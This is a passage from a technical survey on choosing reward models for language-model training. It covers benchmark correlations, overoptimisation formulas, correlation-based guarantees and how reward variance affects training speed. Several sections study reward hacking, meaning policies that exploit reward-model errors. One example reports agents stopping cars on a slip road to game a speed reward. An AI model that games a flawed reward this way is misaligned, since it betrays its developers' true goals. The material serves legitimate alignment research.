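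Two of the six remaining judges had also been trained to give the reasons that Gemini 3 Pro would give. The best policy in each size class was trained with one of these two. These policies averaged 59.7 and 61.7, compared with 57.6 and 59.4 for policies trained with judges that had learned only to give the right verdict. This is good evidence for the training method but weaker evidence for fidelity as a general measure, because the comparison includes judges trained to do well on fidelity.

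Smaller differences in fidelity did not always predict which policy would score higher. Training Qwen3-14B only on verdicts lowered its fidelity on HelpSteer3 from 44.5% to 40.1%, yet the policy it supervised scored slightly higher (59.4 compared with 59.1). Fidelity also can't be measured for scalar reward models, which give no reasons.

### Why the results differ

The range of reward models in a test has a large effect on its validation correlation. Suppose the correlation is r over a wide range of benchmark scores, and a developer considers only candidates whose scores have u times the original standard deviation. If the relationship is a straight line with equally large errors everywhere, the correlation among those candidates is

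r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

With r = 0.87 and u = 0.3, r′ is only 0.47. A benchmark can therefore be very good at separating strong reward models from weak ones and still be mediocre at choosing among the strong ones. Malik and colleagues included very weak reward models, while Frick and colleagues selected theirs from the top of RewardBench. This may be one reason RewardBench scores were no help in Frick and colleagues' test.

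The choice of gold reward also affects the results. In Wen and colleagues' main experiment, the gold and proxy models differed only in their flipped labels, so they probably shared many biases. Human votes and ability tests don't share those biases, but they are affected by other things, such as users' taste in style.

Finally, PPO results depend on the training setup as well as the reward model, which would explain why validation correlations are usually higher for best-of-n than for PPO. The exception is *Personalized RewardBench*, where both correlations are low and best-of-n has the lower one.

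### How precise are these correlations?

A standard way to calculate the margin of error for a correlation r over n independent reward models is Fisher's transformation:

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), with a 95% interval of z ± 1.96/√(n − 3).

For r = 0.6 and n = 10, z is 0.69 and the margin is 0.74. Converting the endpoints back into correlations gives an interval from −0.05 to 0.89, so the result is compatible with both no relationship and a very strong one.

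| Outcome test | Reward models | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, best-of-n | 10 | 0.75 | 0.23 to 0.94 |
| Wen and colleagues, PPO | 10 | 0.61 | −0.03 to 0.90 |
| Malik and colleagues, best-of-16 | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Malik and colleagues, PPO | 17 | 0.72 | 0.36 to 0.89 |
| Frick and colleagues, DPO | 9 | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| Lai and colleagues, accuracy | 7 | 0.37 | −0.53 to 0.88 |
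| Lai and colleagues, fidelity | 7 | 0.95 | 0.68 to 0.99 |

The intervals are rough, particularly for rank correlations and small samples. The formula also assumes that the data have no extreme outliers, so the interval for the 17 PPO runs is too narrow. Leaving out one reward model lowers the correlation for those runs to 0.21, well outside the interval.

For the tests by Wen and colleagues, the table counts the ten reward models rather than the 90 gold–proxy pairs. Treating the pairs as independent would give a much narrower interval for PPO, 0.46 to 0.73. But each reward model appears in 18 pairs, nine times as gold and nine as proxy, so one unusual reward model or one unlucky training run affects many pairs at once. Accuracy is also the same whichever model in a pair is the gold, so there are only 45 different accuracies. The real uncertainty probably lies between the two intervals, but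 the data contain only ten separately trained reward models.

Only the best-of-16 result is precise. The 113 reward models in that test are not fully independent, because many share a base model or training data, but there are enough of them to rule out a weak relationship. For policy training, narrowing the interval around a correlation of 0.6 to between 0.49 and 0.69 would take about 170 independent reward models, each used in at least one separate policy training run.

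## How do correlation and mutual information relate to the gain from optimising a reward?

Most outcome tests have covered too few reward models to show which measure predicts results best, but some of the answer can be calculated. A short formula gives the change in gold reward for an ideal policy, meaning one that exactly maximises the average score minus λ times the KL divergence. Under gentle optimisation this change depends on the within-prompt correlation, but under strong optimisation a few rare answers can determine it.

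### The covariance identity

The ideal policy weights each of the starting policy's answers by w = exp(s/λ), where s is the answer's score. With g for the gold reward and E for an average over the starting policy's answers to one prompt, the ideal policy's average gold reward is E[gw]/E[w]. Subtracting the starting average gives

change in gold reward = E[gw]/E[w] − E[g] = Cov(g, w)/E[w].

The second step uses only the definition of covariance, E[gw] − E[g]E[w].

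Suppose the starting policy is equally likely to give a good answer, with a gold reward of 1 and a score of 1, or a bad answer, with 0 for both. With λ = 1, the weights are 2.72 and 1. Their average is 1.86 and their covariance with the gold reward is 0.43, so the average gold reward rises by 0.43/1.86 = 0.23, from 0.50 to 0.73.

The right-hand side of the formula can be estimated from the starting policy's answers, so a developer who has gold labels for a sample of them can estimate the gain before training anything. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves the identity and suggests using it to choose between reward models, but does not test that use, because its experiments used the same reward for training and evaluation. In those experiments, the estimate usually stabilised with fewer than 1,000 sampled answers per prompt, but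 needed more when λ was small.

### Gentle optimisation

When λ is large compared with the spread of the scores, exp(s/λ) is close to 1 + s/λ. The identity then becomes

change in gold reward ≈ Cov(g, s)/λ = ρσ_gσ_s/λ,

where ρ is the correlation between score and gold reward, and σ_g and σ_s are their standard deviations. The same approximation gives a KL divergence of σ_s²/(2λ²), so σ_s/λ is about √(2 × KL). Substituting this gives

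change in gold reward ≈ ρ × σ_g × √(2 × KL).

In the example with two answers, ρ is 1, σ_g is 0.5 and the KL divergence is 0.11. The formula predicts a gain of 0.24, close to the true 0.23. If scores and gold rewards follow a joint normal distribution, the formula is exact however small λ is.

With a KL divergence of 0.5, the gain is ρ standard deviations of the gold reward, where ρ is the reward model's correlation with the gold reward. A reward model with half the correlation needs four times the KL divergence for the same gain.

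For many prompts, the same derivation uses the covariance and variances among answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts, so ρ is the within-prompt correlation rather than the correlation pooled across prompts.

No training method can gain more than this formula gives for a correlation of 1. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, shows that the gain in any reward is at most σ√(2 × KL) if the reward is sub-Gaussian under the starting policy, which means roughly that extreme values are no more common than in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For normal rewards, a reward model therefore delivers a fraction ρ of the largest possible gain.

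### Recovery in best-of-n

Best-of-n selection recovers the same share of the possible gain. If score and gold reward are jointly normal, an answer whose score is z standard deviations above average has an expected gold reward ρz standard deviations above average. The highest of n scores is on average m standard deviations above the mean, where m is 1.03 for n = 4 and 1.77 for n = 16. Selecting by score therefore gains ρ × σ_g × m on average, while perfect selection gains σ_g × m. Recovery is the ratio of these two gains, which is ρ for every n.

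In Landesberg's main study, recovery was 21% at a within-prompt correlation of 0.27. Ties can explain part of the shortfall, and real gold rewards may not be normally distributed. For the five other judges, recovery was also within six percentage points of the within-prompt correlation, so the formula is a reasonable first estimate. It fails when gold reward does not rise steadily with score, as in the earlier example of scoring answers by word count, where the correlation was 0.31 but recovery was −67%.

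Best-of-n also comes close to the largest gain possible at its KL divergence. When scores are normally distributed, best-of-16 raises the average score by 1.77 standard deviations, compared with 1.92 for the ideal policy at the same divergence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-n stayed close to the theoretical limit on a summarisation task and a safety task, for n up to 10,000. PPO, DPO and GRPO (another policy-gradient algorithm) fell well short of the limit, even with the best settings from an extensive search. A real training run may therefore gain much less from a given KL divergence than the formula for the ideal policy gives.

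### Mutual information as a ceiling

Mutual information limits the gain from any method of selection. The result comes from statistics, where analysts tend to report their most striking finding. For example, someone who tests 2,000 genes and reports the one most strongly correlated with weight loss will usually overstate the correlation. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, proved that the average overstatement is at most σ√(2I), where I is the mutual information between the choice and the values it was made from.

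The theorem also applies when the values are the gold rewards of n sampled answers and the choice is the answer that a developer keeps. It then gives

gain in gold reward ≤ σ_g × √(2 × I(T; G)),

where T is the choice and G stands for the gold rewards of all n answers. The information is in nats (1 bit is 0.693 nats), and the gold reward must be sub-Gaussian. By the data-processing inequality, a choice based on scores cannot contain more information about G than the scores do. The ceiling therefore holds for every way of using the scores, including after a developer has recalibrated or reversed them.

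One bit of information allows a gain of at most 1.18 standard deviations. Choosing perfectly between two answers provides one bit but gains only 0.56 standard deviations, less than half the limit. The limit becomes more accurate as the number of answers grows. Choosing perfectly among 16 answers provides 4 bits, for which the limit is 2.35 standard deviations and the actual gain is 1.77.

Ties in a judge's scores lower the ceiling on the gain. If a judge always identifies the best four of 16 answers but gives them the same score, the developer has to pick one of the four at random. The choice then contains 2 bits of information instead of 4, and the ceiling falls to 1.67 standard deviations, the same as for a perfect choice among four answers.

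The theorem limits losses as well as gains, so the limit is the same for a reward model that ranks every answer backwards. Correlation gives the direction of the change and, when scores and gold rewards are jointly normal, its size. For best-of-4 with a correlation of 0.27, the four scores contain 0.22 bits of information about the four gold rewards. This allows a gain of up to 0.55 standard deviations, but the actual gain is 0.28, and no other selection rule would do better with these scores.

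### What independent noise would predict

A high score can reflect real quality or an error in the reward model's favour. In the noise model that Wen and colleagues used, the score equals the gold reward plus independent normal noise. The gain in gold reward is then a fixed share of the gain in score:

gold gain / score gain = σ_g² / (σ_g² + σ_noise²) = ρ².

This differs from recovery, which compares the result with perfect selection and equals ρ. Combining the formula with the one for pairwise accuracy gives the following values.

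| Pairwise accuracy | Correlation ρ | Share of score gain that is real |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 10% |
| 75% | 0.71 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.95 | 90% |

Independent errors partly cancel when a developer averages several reward models. If four models with independent errors each have a correlation of 0.5 with the gold reward, their average has a correlation of 0.76. If half of the noise variance is common to all four, the average reaches only 0.59, and adding more such models cannot raise it above 0.63. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove the more general result that, as the number of averaged models grows, the trained policy approaches the one that their shared average score would produce, including the effects of any bias in that average.

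Under the noise model, stronger optimisation wastes effort but never lowers the gold reward. Some of the best-of-n experiments by Wen and colleagues fit this prediction. The gold reward barely declined as n grew when it came from a reward model trained on unaltered labels, but when it came from one trained with 15% of its labels flipped, selection with nearly every proxy eventually lowered it. Pairs of gold and proxy models with similar accuracy behaved differently, so accuracy could not be used to tell which pairs were at risk of a decline.

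### Overoptimisation

The gold reward can fall when some rare answers have high scores and low quality. Suppose a starting policy gives three kinds of answer to a prompt:

- good answers, 49.9% of the time, with a gold reward of 1 and a score of 1
- poor answers, 50% of the time, with a gold reward of 0 and a score of 0
- nonsense, 0.1% of the time, with a gold reward of 0 and a score of 5

The correlation between score and gold reward is 0.95. The table shows the ideal policy for three values of λ.

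| | KL divergence | Share of nonsense | Average score | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| λ = 2 | 0.04 | 0.9% | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| λ = 1 | 0.35 | 7.4% | 1.05 | 0.68 |
| λ = 0.5 | 5.42 | 84.0% | 4.34 | 0.14 |

Correlation weights each answer by how often the starting policy gives it, so the nonsense barely affects it. The covariance identity also multiplies the nonsense's weight by exp(5/λ). This factor is about 148 for λ = 1 and 22,000 for λ = 0.5, because halving λ squares it.

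In the 2022 experiments of Gao and colleagues, the gold reward at first rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, then levelled off or fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. For reinforcement learning, they described the gold reward with the curve

R(d) = d(α − β log d), where d = √KL.

The constants α and β depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. With α = 2 and β = 1, the gold reward peaks at a KL divergence of 7.4 and returns to its starting level at a KL divergence of 54.6.

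Later work found the same rise and fall in DPO and similar methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the curve to win rates judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the results support a rise and fall but don't specifically support the logarithmic term.

Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of preference data but found no clear rule for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, the gain in gold reward from M comparisons is at most

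σ × √(2 × min(KL, log(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of all answers that are suitable for a given prompt. More KL divergence stops helping once it exceeds the logarithm, so they recommend a limit on KL divergence of roughly log(pM). More data raises the ceiling slowly. If p is 1, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only 24%.

Experiments tested the predicted growth with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The theory is less realistic than this fit suggests, because it treats the quality of each answer as independent of every other answer's, whereas real reward models are useful because they generalise to answers that nobody has compared.

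### Low average error and positive correlation are not enough

A reward model can have a small error on its training data and still produce a policy with high regret, as Fluri, Lang and colleagues point out in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). In the example with nonsense, the score is wrong by 5 points for one answer in 1,000, so the average error is only 0.005. More generally, an average error of ε allows an error as large as ε/p on an answer with probability p. A small enough average error would still rule out serious harm, but how small it must be depends on the rarest answer that training could make common.

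A limit on the largest error gives much better protection. If every score is within ε of the gold reward, choosing the highest-scoring answer can cost at most 2ε compared with choosing the best one. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, use a measure that covers the range between average and largest error:

(1/β) × log E[exp(β(g − s)²)].

As β approaches 0, this error measure becomes the mean squared error, and as β grows, it approaches the largest squared error. In the example with nonsense, it rises from 0.025 near β = 0 to 11.2 at β = 0.5 and towards 25 for very large β. The same paper studies a softer version of best-of-n, which picks one of the n answers at random but favours those with higher scores. The softer version reduced overoptimisation, particularly with poor reward models.

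Optimising a flawed reward has also done harm in practice, even when it correlated positively with the true reward. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports experiments that trained agents on nine flawed rewards in four simulated environments: traffic, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and a video game. For five of the rewards, more capable agents achieved a lower true reward. In one traffic task, the flawed reward was average speed and the true goal was a short commute. Small models learned to merge onto a motorway, while larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road so that the more numerous cars on the motorway would not have to slow down.

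Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the flawed and true rewards over 30 runs, both early in training and for the agent with the highest flawed reward. It was usually lower for the trained agent but still positive, even in some cases where the true reward had fallen. This can happen because correlation measures how two rewards vary together around their averages, not whether the average true reward has dropped since training began. Correlation was still informative, since the true reward did not fall for the pairs of rewards with very high correlations and fell most where the correlation was negative.

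### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty limits overoptimisation only if very large errors are rare enough. Suppose the probability that a score is too high by more than t points is 1/t³ for t above 1. Errors above 1,000 points then occur in one answer in a billion. If training raises that share to 1% of answers, the average score rises by more than 10 points but the KL divergence is only 0.15. The other 99% of answers can stay as they were, so the policy has a much higher score and almost the same quality.

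With normal errors of standard deviation 1, the same change would require a KL divergence of about 5,000, because errors that large are almost impossible under the starting policy. The 1/t³ distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that its extreme values become rare so slowly that the average weight E[exp(s/λ)] in the covariance identity is infinite for every λ.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that, with heavy-tailed errors, some policies can achieve an arbitrarily high proxy reward while being no better than the starting policy. With light-tailed errors, weakening the KL penalty lets the optimal policy reach arbitrarily high true quality. They searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found results consistent with light tails, though a finite search cannot rule out rare answers with enormous scores. They also warn that future reward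 sources could have heavy tails.

### A guarantee based on correlation

Correlation can guarantee an improvement if the policy does not move too far. The measure of distance here is the chi-squared divergence,

χ² = E[(π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1)²],

where E is an average over the starting policy's answers. It penalises large increases in the probability of rare answers much more than KL divergence does. If an answer's probability rises from 0.01% to 1% and the others shrink in proportion, the KL divergence is only 0.04, but the chi-squared divergence is 0.98.

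Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proved that

gold gain / σ_g ≥ (1/ρ) × (a − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)),

where a is the gain in score divided by σ_s. Both ρ and the standard deviations refer to the starting policy. Their theorem uses a correlation over all prompts and answers, but applying it to one prompt at a time gives a version based on the correlation among that prompt's answers. If the right-hand side is above zero, the policy has improved.

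Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found the worst outcome among all gold rewards that have the given correlation with the score:

gold gain / σ_g ≥ ρa − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − a²).

The first term is the part of the gold reward that the score predicts. The rest of the gold reward is uncorrelated with the score under the starting policy, but training could still lower it. The second term is the most that training could lower it at a given chi-squared divergence. In the example with nonsense, this guarantee equals the actual change for every λ, so a stronger one would need further information.

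The next table applies both guarantees to best-of-n with normal scores and a correlation of 0.9. It uses Mroueh's formula for the chi-squared divergence of best-of-n, (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). Gains are in standard deviations of the gold reward.

| n | Gain with normal noise | Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee | Liu and colleagues' guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 1.59 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
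| 64 | 2.11 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

Even a correlation of 0.9 does not guarantee any improvement from best-of-64, although a large gain is likely. A correlation of 0.27 does not guarantee improvement even from best-of-4. The guarantees allow for errors concentrated in exactly the answers that selection favours, which is more pessimistic than most real cases.

Laidlaw and colleagues also used the chi-squared divergence as a penalty during training. In their language model experiment, the starting policy had a gold reward of 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced it to 9.16. Both penalties prevented this drop. With the best penalty strength for each method, the gold reward reached 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty. This difference of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation between training runs with the KL penalty, which was 0.27, so the experiment gives only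 weak support for preferring chi-squared.

Liu and colleagues instead trained policies to do well under the worst gold reward consistent with an assumed correlation. These policies had better worst-case results than those trained with the earlier method, which is to be expected because training and evaluation used the same definition of the worst case. They were competitive with the earlier method's policies on the actual gold reward. Liu and colleagues had no principled way to choose the correlation, so they tried several values and used 0.4 for the language model.

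Both methods rely on the true correlation under the starting policy, which a developer can only estimate from a sample. In the example with nonsense, a sample of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of containing no nonsense. The measured correlation would then be 1, and both guarantees would wrongly imply the full gain at any distance from the starting policy. From the same sample, the covariance identity would predict a gold reward of 0.88 for λ = 0.5, when the true value is 0.14.

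## How much of a reward model's signal can the model in training use?

The formulas for the ideal policy describe the end point of training but don't give the time needed to reach it. Real training takes many small steps, each using the scores of a few sampled answers, and developers stop when the budget runs out. A reward model can therefore rank every answer correctly and still produce a poor policy, because the policy has changed little by the time training stops.

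### Why nearly equal scores slow training down

A language model turns internal numbers, called logits, into probabilities. In the simplest case, the policy has one logit for each complete answer. A small policy-gradient step then changes the logit of answer y in proportion to

π(y) × (s(y) − V),

where π(y) is the answer's probability, s(y) is its score and V is the policy's average score for the prompt.

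Suppose a policy gives each of two answers half the time. If they score 1 and 0, the changes are +0.25 and −0.25. If they score 0.51 and 0.49, the ranking is the same, but the changes are +0.005 and −0.005, fifty times smaller.

The squares of these changes add up to Σ π(y)²(s(y) − V)². Reward variance is Σ π(y)(s(y) − V)², which is at least as large because no probability exceeds 1. The gradient is therefore never longer than the standard deviation of the scores. When a policy's likely answers all have similar scores, the training objective is almost flat around that policy. A large gap in score adds little variance if it involves an answer the policy rarely gives. If one answer in 10,000 scores 1 and the rest score 0, the variance is about 0.0001.

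A flat start would matter little if the slope could steepen quickly. Razin and colleagues proved that it can't, because low variance makes the higher derivatives of the objective small too. For a model that writes one token at a time, the training time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least

C / (average reward variance)^(1/3).

The variance is taken over the starting policy's answers and averaged over the training prompts, and time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. C depends on the size of the gain, the KL penalty, the maximum answer length and how sensitive the model's outputs are to its weights. The result holds for gains in any reward, so low variance in the proxy reward also delays gains in the gold reward.

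Cutting the variance to a thousandth raises this minimum time tenfold. For a policy with one logit per answer, the power is 1/2, so the same cut raises the minimum about 32-fold. The bound is very loose because calculating C involves dividing by eight times the squared answer length, or about 2.1 million for answers of up to 512 tokens. The bound shows that low variance slows training, but developers can't use it to predict how many steps a run will need.

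### Why perfect accuracy doesn't guarantee fast training

Scores of 0.502, 0.501 and 0.500 rank three answers perfectly, and would still do so if the gaps between them were a thousand times smaller. Razin and colleagues used this fact to prove that, for any starting policy, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow.

They also proved that training can be much faster with an almost completely inaccurate reward model. This reward model gives one very good answer by far the highest score and ranks the others in reverse order. With 100 possible answers, it correctly orders only the 99 pairs that include the good answer, out of 4,950, so its accuracy is 2%. Training still works because the policy only has to learn that one answer. This can take longer the more rarely the policy gives that answer at the start, and the KL penalty must not be too strong.

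This doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. The full theorem says that slow and fast reward models exist at almost every level of accuracy.

### What the experiments found

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model. They used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the gold reward. They trained five proxies on pairs of answers labeled by ArmoRM, varying how many of the training prompts had answers from the policy itself. The sixth reward was ArmoRM with its scores divided by 1,000 for half the prompts, which doesn't change how it ranks the answers to any prompt.

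| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the data set's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% policy answers | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Proxy, 75% | 0.62 | 66% | 73% |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Proxy, 25% | 0.44 | 62% | 75% |
| Proxy, 0% | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The researchers first divided each reward's scores by their standard deviation over all prompts and answers. This makes the total variance 1, so the reward variance in the table is the share of the total that lies among answers to the same prompt. The gold reward's variance in the table is low because its scores vary mostly between prompts.

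The compressed gold reward improved the policy more slowly than most of the less accurate proxies did, and early in training a proxy even did better than the gold reward itself. With longer training, the gold reward of policies trained on proxies levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Accurate rewards also achieved the same gold reward with less KL divergence. This agrees with the approximation for the ideal policy, ρ × σ_g × √(2 × KL), in which the gain in gold reward at a given KL divergence depends on the correlation ρ but not on the variance of the reward used in training, which affects how fast the policy moves.

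The researchers repeated the experiment with a smaller policy and then varied other parts of the set-up. The table gives Pearson correlations with the rise in proxy or gold reward after one epoch of training. "Combined" is the average of reward variance and accuracy.

| Experiment | Variance and proxy gain | Variance and gold gain | Accuracy on the policy's answers and gold gain | Combined and gold gain |
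|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia 1B, different initial fine-tuning | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Pythia 1B, different gold reward | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 1B, different normalisation | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.81 |

Reward variance is a good predictor of how fast the proxy reward rises, but outside the first experiment it only weakly predicts the gold reward. The combined measure was the best predictor every time.

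Each correlation covers only six reward models, so even the correlation of 0.83 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.98. The main experiment also can't separate the effects of variance and accuracy very well, because the two have a correlation of 0.999 across its five trained proxies. Only the compressed gold reward, which the researchers built to separate the two, breaks this pattern, and it accounts for the negative correlation in the first row.

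### The best reward model depends on the policy

A reward model can separate one policy's answers well and another's hardly at all. Suppose a prompt has two excellent answers, A and B. One reward model gives A a score of 1 and everything else −1, and another does the same for B. If a policy answers A 20% of the time and B once in a million, its reward variance is 0.64 under the first reward model and 0.000004 under the second, so it would learn quickly only from the first. A policy with those two probabilities swapped would learn quickly only from the second. Razin and colleagues proved that this can happen even when both policies start with the same average gold reward.

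They then trained six policies with four public reward models. The table shows the rise in gold reward, with each reward model's RewardBench score in brackets. "Fine-tuned" policies had been trained only on example answers, while "Instruct" policies had already completed their developer's full training.

| Starting policy | GRM-Llama (90.9) | GRM-Gemma (88.4) | Tulu (74.5) | RM-Gemma (65.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
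| Pythia 1B, fine-tuned | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Pythia 2.8B, fine-tuned | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The Tulu reward model was the best choice for one version of Llama 3.2 1B and the worst for the other. The evidence that the best choice depends on the policy is weaker for the larger policies. GRM-Llama came first for all three, though its lead on the last one is well within the variation between runs.

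The reward model with the highest reward variance isn't always the best one to train with. RM-Gemma had the highest variance for all six policies, and training with it raised proxy reward the most each time. But it was the least accurate on the policies' own answers, and for four of the six policies it raised gold reward the least.

The training algorithm matters too. When GRPO replaced the original method, Tulu no longer had the largest gain on the fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B. Its gain was 0.274, compared with 0.279 to 0.290 for the others.

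### Variance without information

Scoring answers 0 or 1 by coin toss, the earlier example of variance without information, gives a reward variance of 0.25, the highest possible on that scale. If the judge tossed the coin again each time it saw an answer, every answer would have an average score of 0.5, so the exact gradient would be zero. Updates from sampled answers would change the policy in random directions.

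If the judge instead gave each answer a random score and remembered it, the proxy reward would rise steadily as the policy learned to give answers that happened to score 1, but the gold reward would not rise with it. A developer could detect a judge that draws a new random score each time by having it score the same answers twice, but would need labels of answer quality to detect one that remembers its scores.

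High information doesn't guarantee high variance either. In the earlier example with two prompts and four reward models, models B and D both provided 2 bits, but D's reward variance was 10,000 times smaller. Only a variance of exactly zero guarantees that the rewards carry no information about a prompt's answers.

### What normalising scores within a group changes

GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 3, 2, 2 and 1 become credits of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Scores of 2.01, 2.00, 2.00 and 1.99 become the same credits, so models B and D would train a policy in the same way. Normalizing the scores this way fixes the simplest cause of slow training, a reward model whose scores are all close together.

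When all the answers in a group have the same score, there is no difference to normalise, so the group still produces no update. Normalisation also doesn't make the policy try rarer answers. If the only good answer has a probability of one in 1,000, a group of eight will include it 0.8% of the time, however much credit it would receive.

Rescaling each group's scores to the same spread also enlarges noise. If four answers are equally good and a judge's scores differ only by chance, the credits will be as large as they would be for answers of very different quality. Razin and colleagues give a similar warning about multiplying all scores by a constant. In their preliminary tests, doing so didn't change the pattern of results, perhaps partly because their optimiser, Adam, already adjusts each update to the recent size of the gradients.

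The small scale of the rewards doesn't seem to be the whole problem. For the last row of the correlation table, the researchers rescaled every reward model to the same average reward variance before training. The original variance still correlated at 0.94 with the proxy gain. Its correlation with the gold gain was only 0.28, below the 0.42 for accuracy, but six reward models are too few to conclude much from that difference.

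Normalising rewards within groups also changes how much weight each prompt gets. If a task is scored pass or fail and the policy's pass rate is p, the standard deviation of the reward is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 at a pass rate of 50% and about 0.1 at 1%. In large groups, dividing by the standard deviation therefore increases the weight of the 1% prompt relative to the 50% prompt by a factor of about five.

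### Bits per training episode

An episode is one complete attempt at a task, including any reasoning before the final answer. A signal can't carry more information than its entropy, so a pass-or-fail reward carries at most H(p) bits per episode.

| Pass rate | Reward variance | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 bit |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.47 bits |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.08 bits |
| 0.1% | 0.0010 | 0.01 bits |

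Both quantities are highest at a pass rate of 50% and fall to zero as the pass rate approaches 0 or 100%. At a pass rate of 1%, 92% of groups of eight answers contain no passing answer, so the policy learns nothing from them.

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares the information a model gets from rewards with what it gets from pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. The essay estimates that each token provides about 3 bits for most of pre-training. A pass-or-fail reward provides at most 0.0001 bits per token when it follows 10,000 tokens of reasoning, and at most 0.000001 when it follows a million tokens of work by an agent. The essay argues that reinforcement learning succeeds because a little information is enough to teach a narrow skill very well. It predicts that models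 trained this way will improve less in areas their developers didn't train them on.

The essay acknowledges that these are upper limits, that graded rewards could carry more, and that knowing whether an attempt succeeded may be worth more than knowing the wording of a random web comment. The problem is also milder for ordinary reward models, where a score with 20 levels for a 500-token answer can carry up to 4.3 bits, or about 0.009 bits per token.

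Critics replied in 2026 that counting bits predicts the wrong results. Reinforcement learning can turn a model that rarely succeeds at a task into one that nearly always does within a few hundred or thousand steps, far faster than pre-training. Bit-counting also implies that a policy should learn more from imitating its own successful answers than from reinforcement learning, because imitation provides a signal at every token, but the critics say this works less well in practice. They think most of the information in next-token prediction concerns details that don't affect success, and that these details obscure the useful information.

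If a policy passes 10% of the time, it could pass every time by keeping its successful answers in the same proportions and dropping the rest. The new policy's KL divergence from the old one would be log₂ 10, or only about 3.3 bits per prompt. It would be about 6.6 bits if the policy started from a pass rate of 1%. It would be only about 20 bits from a pass rate of one in a million, but the policy would almost never produce a success to learn from. So reinforcement learning can work well on a model that is already fairly capable and fail on one that isn't.

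The reply assumes that the reward measures success. Some of the information in a reward model's scores may be about length or style, and a policy can learn to exploit those as efficiently as it learns to succeed.

### When a wrong score helps

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, by an overlapping group of Princeton researchers, classifies wrong scores by their effect on policy-gradient training. It finds that a policy can get stuck on a mediocre answer, in which case scoring that answer too low speeds up training.

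In the paper's example, the best answer has a gold reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and three bad ones have −1 each. The table applies the formula for the change in a logit to one of the paper's starting policies, first with the gold rewards and then with the mediocre answer wrongly scored −1.

| Answer | Starting probability | Change with true rewards | Change with the wrong score |
|---|---|---|---|
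| Best | 5% | +0.05 | +0.095 |
| Mediocre | 50% | +0.40 | −0.05 |
| Each bad answer | 15% | −0.15 | −0.015 |

With the true rewards, the mediocre answer's logit rises eight times as fast as the best answer's, because the policy gives the mediocre answer ten times as often. The best answer becomes less likely at first, even though its logit is rising. Soon the policy gives the mediocre answer nearly every time, so the scores hardly vary and training stalls. With the wrong score, only the best answer's logit rises, so the policy moves straight towards it.

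The true rewards have perfect accuracy and a starting reward variance of 0.82. The wrong score has an accuracy of 70% and a variance of 0.19, yet the policy trains faster on it. Neither measure reveals the problem at the start, because the variance collapses only during training. The paper proves that the delay grows without limit as the best answer becomes rarer.

This proof assumes that learning one answer has no direct effect on the others' logits. In a real language model, similar answers share much of the same computation. If the mediocre answer resembles the best one, learning it may help the model learn the best one, and scoring it low could do harm.

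| Error | Usual effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad answer scores higher than the best one | Harmful, because the policy may learn the bad answer |
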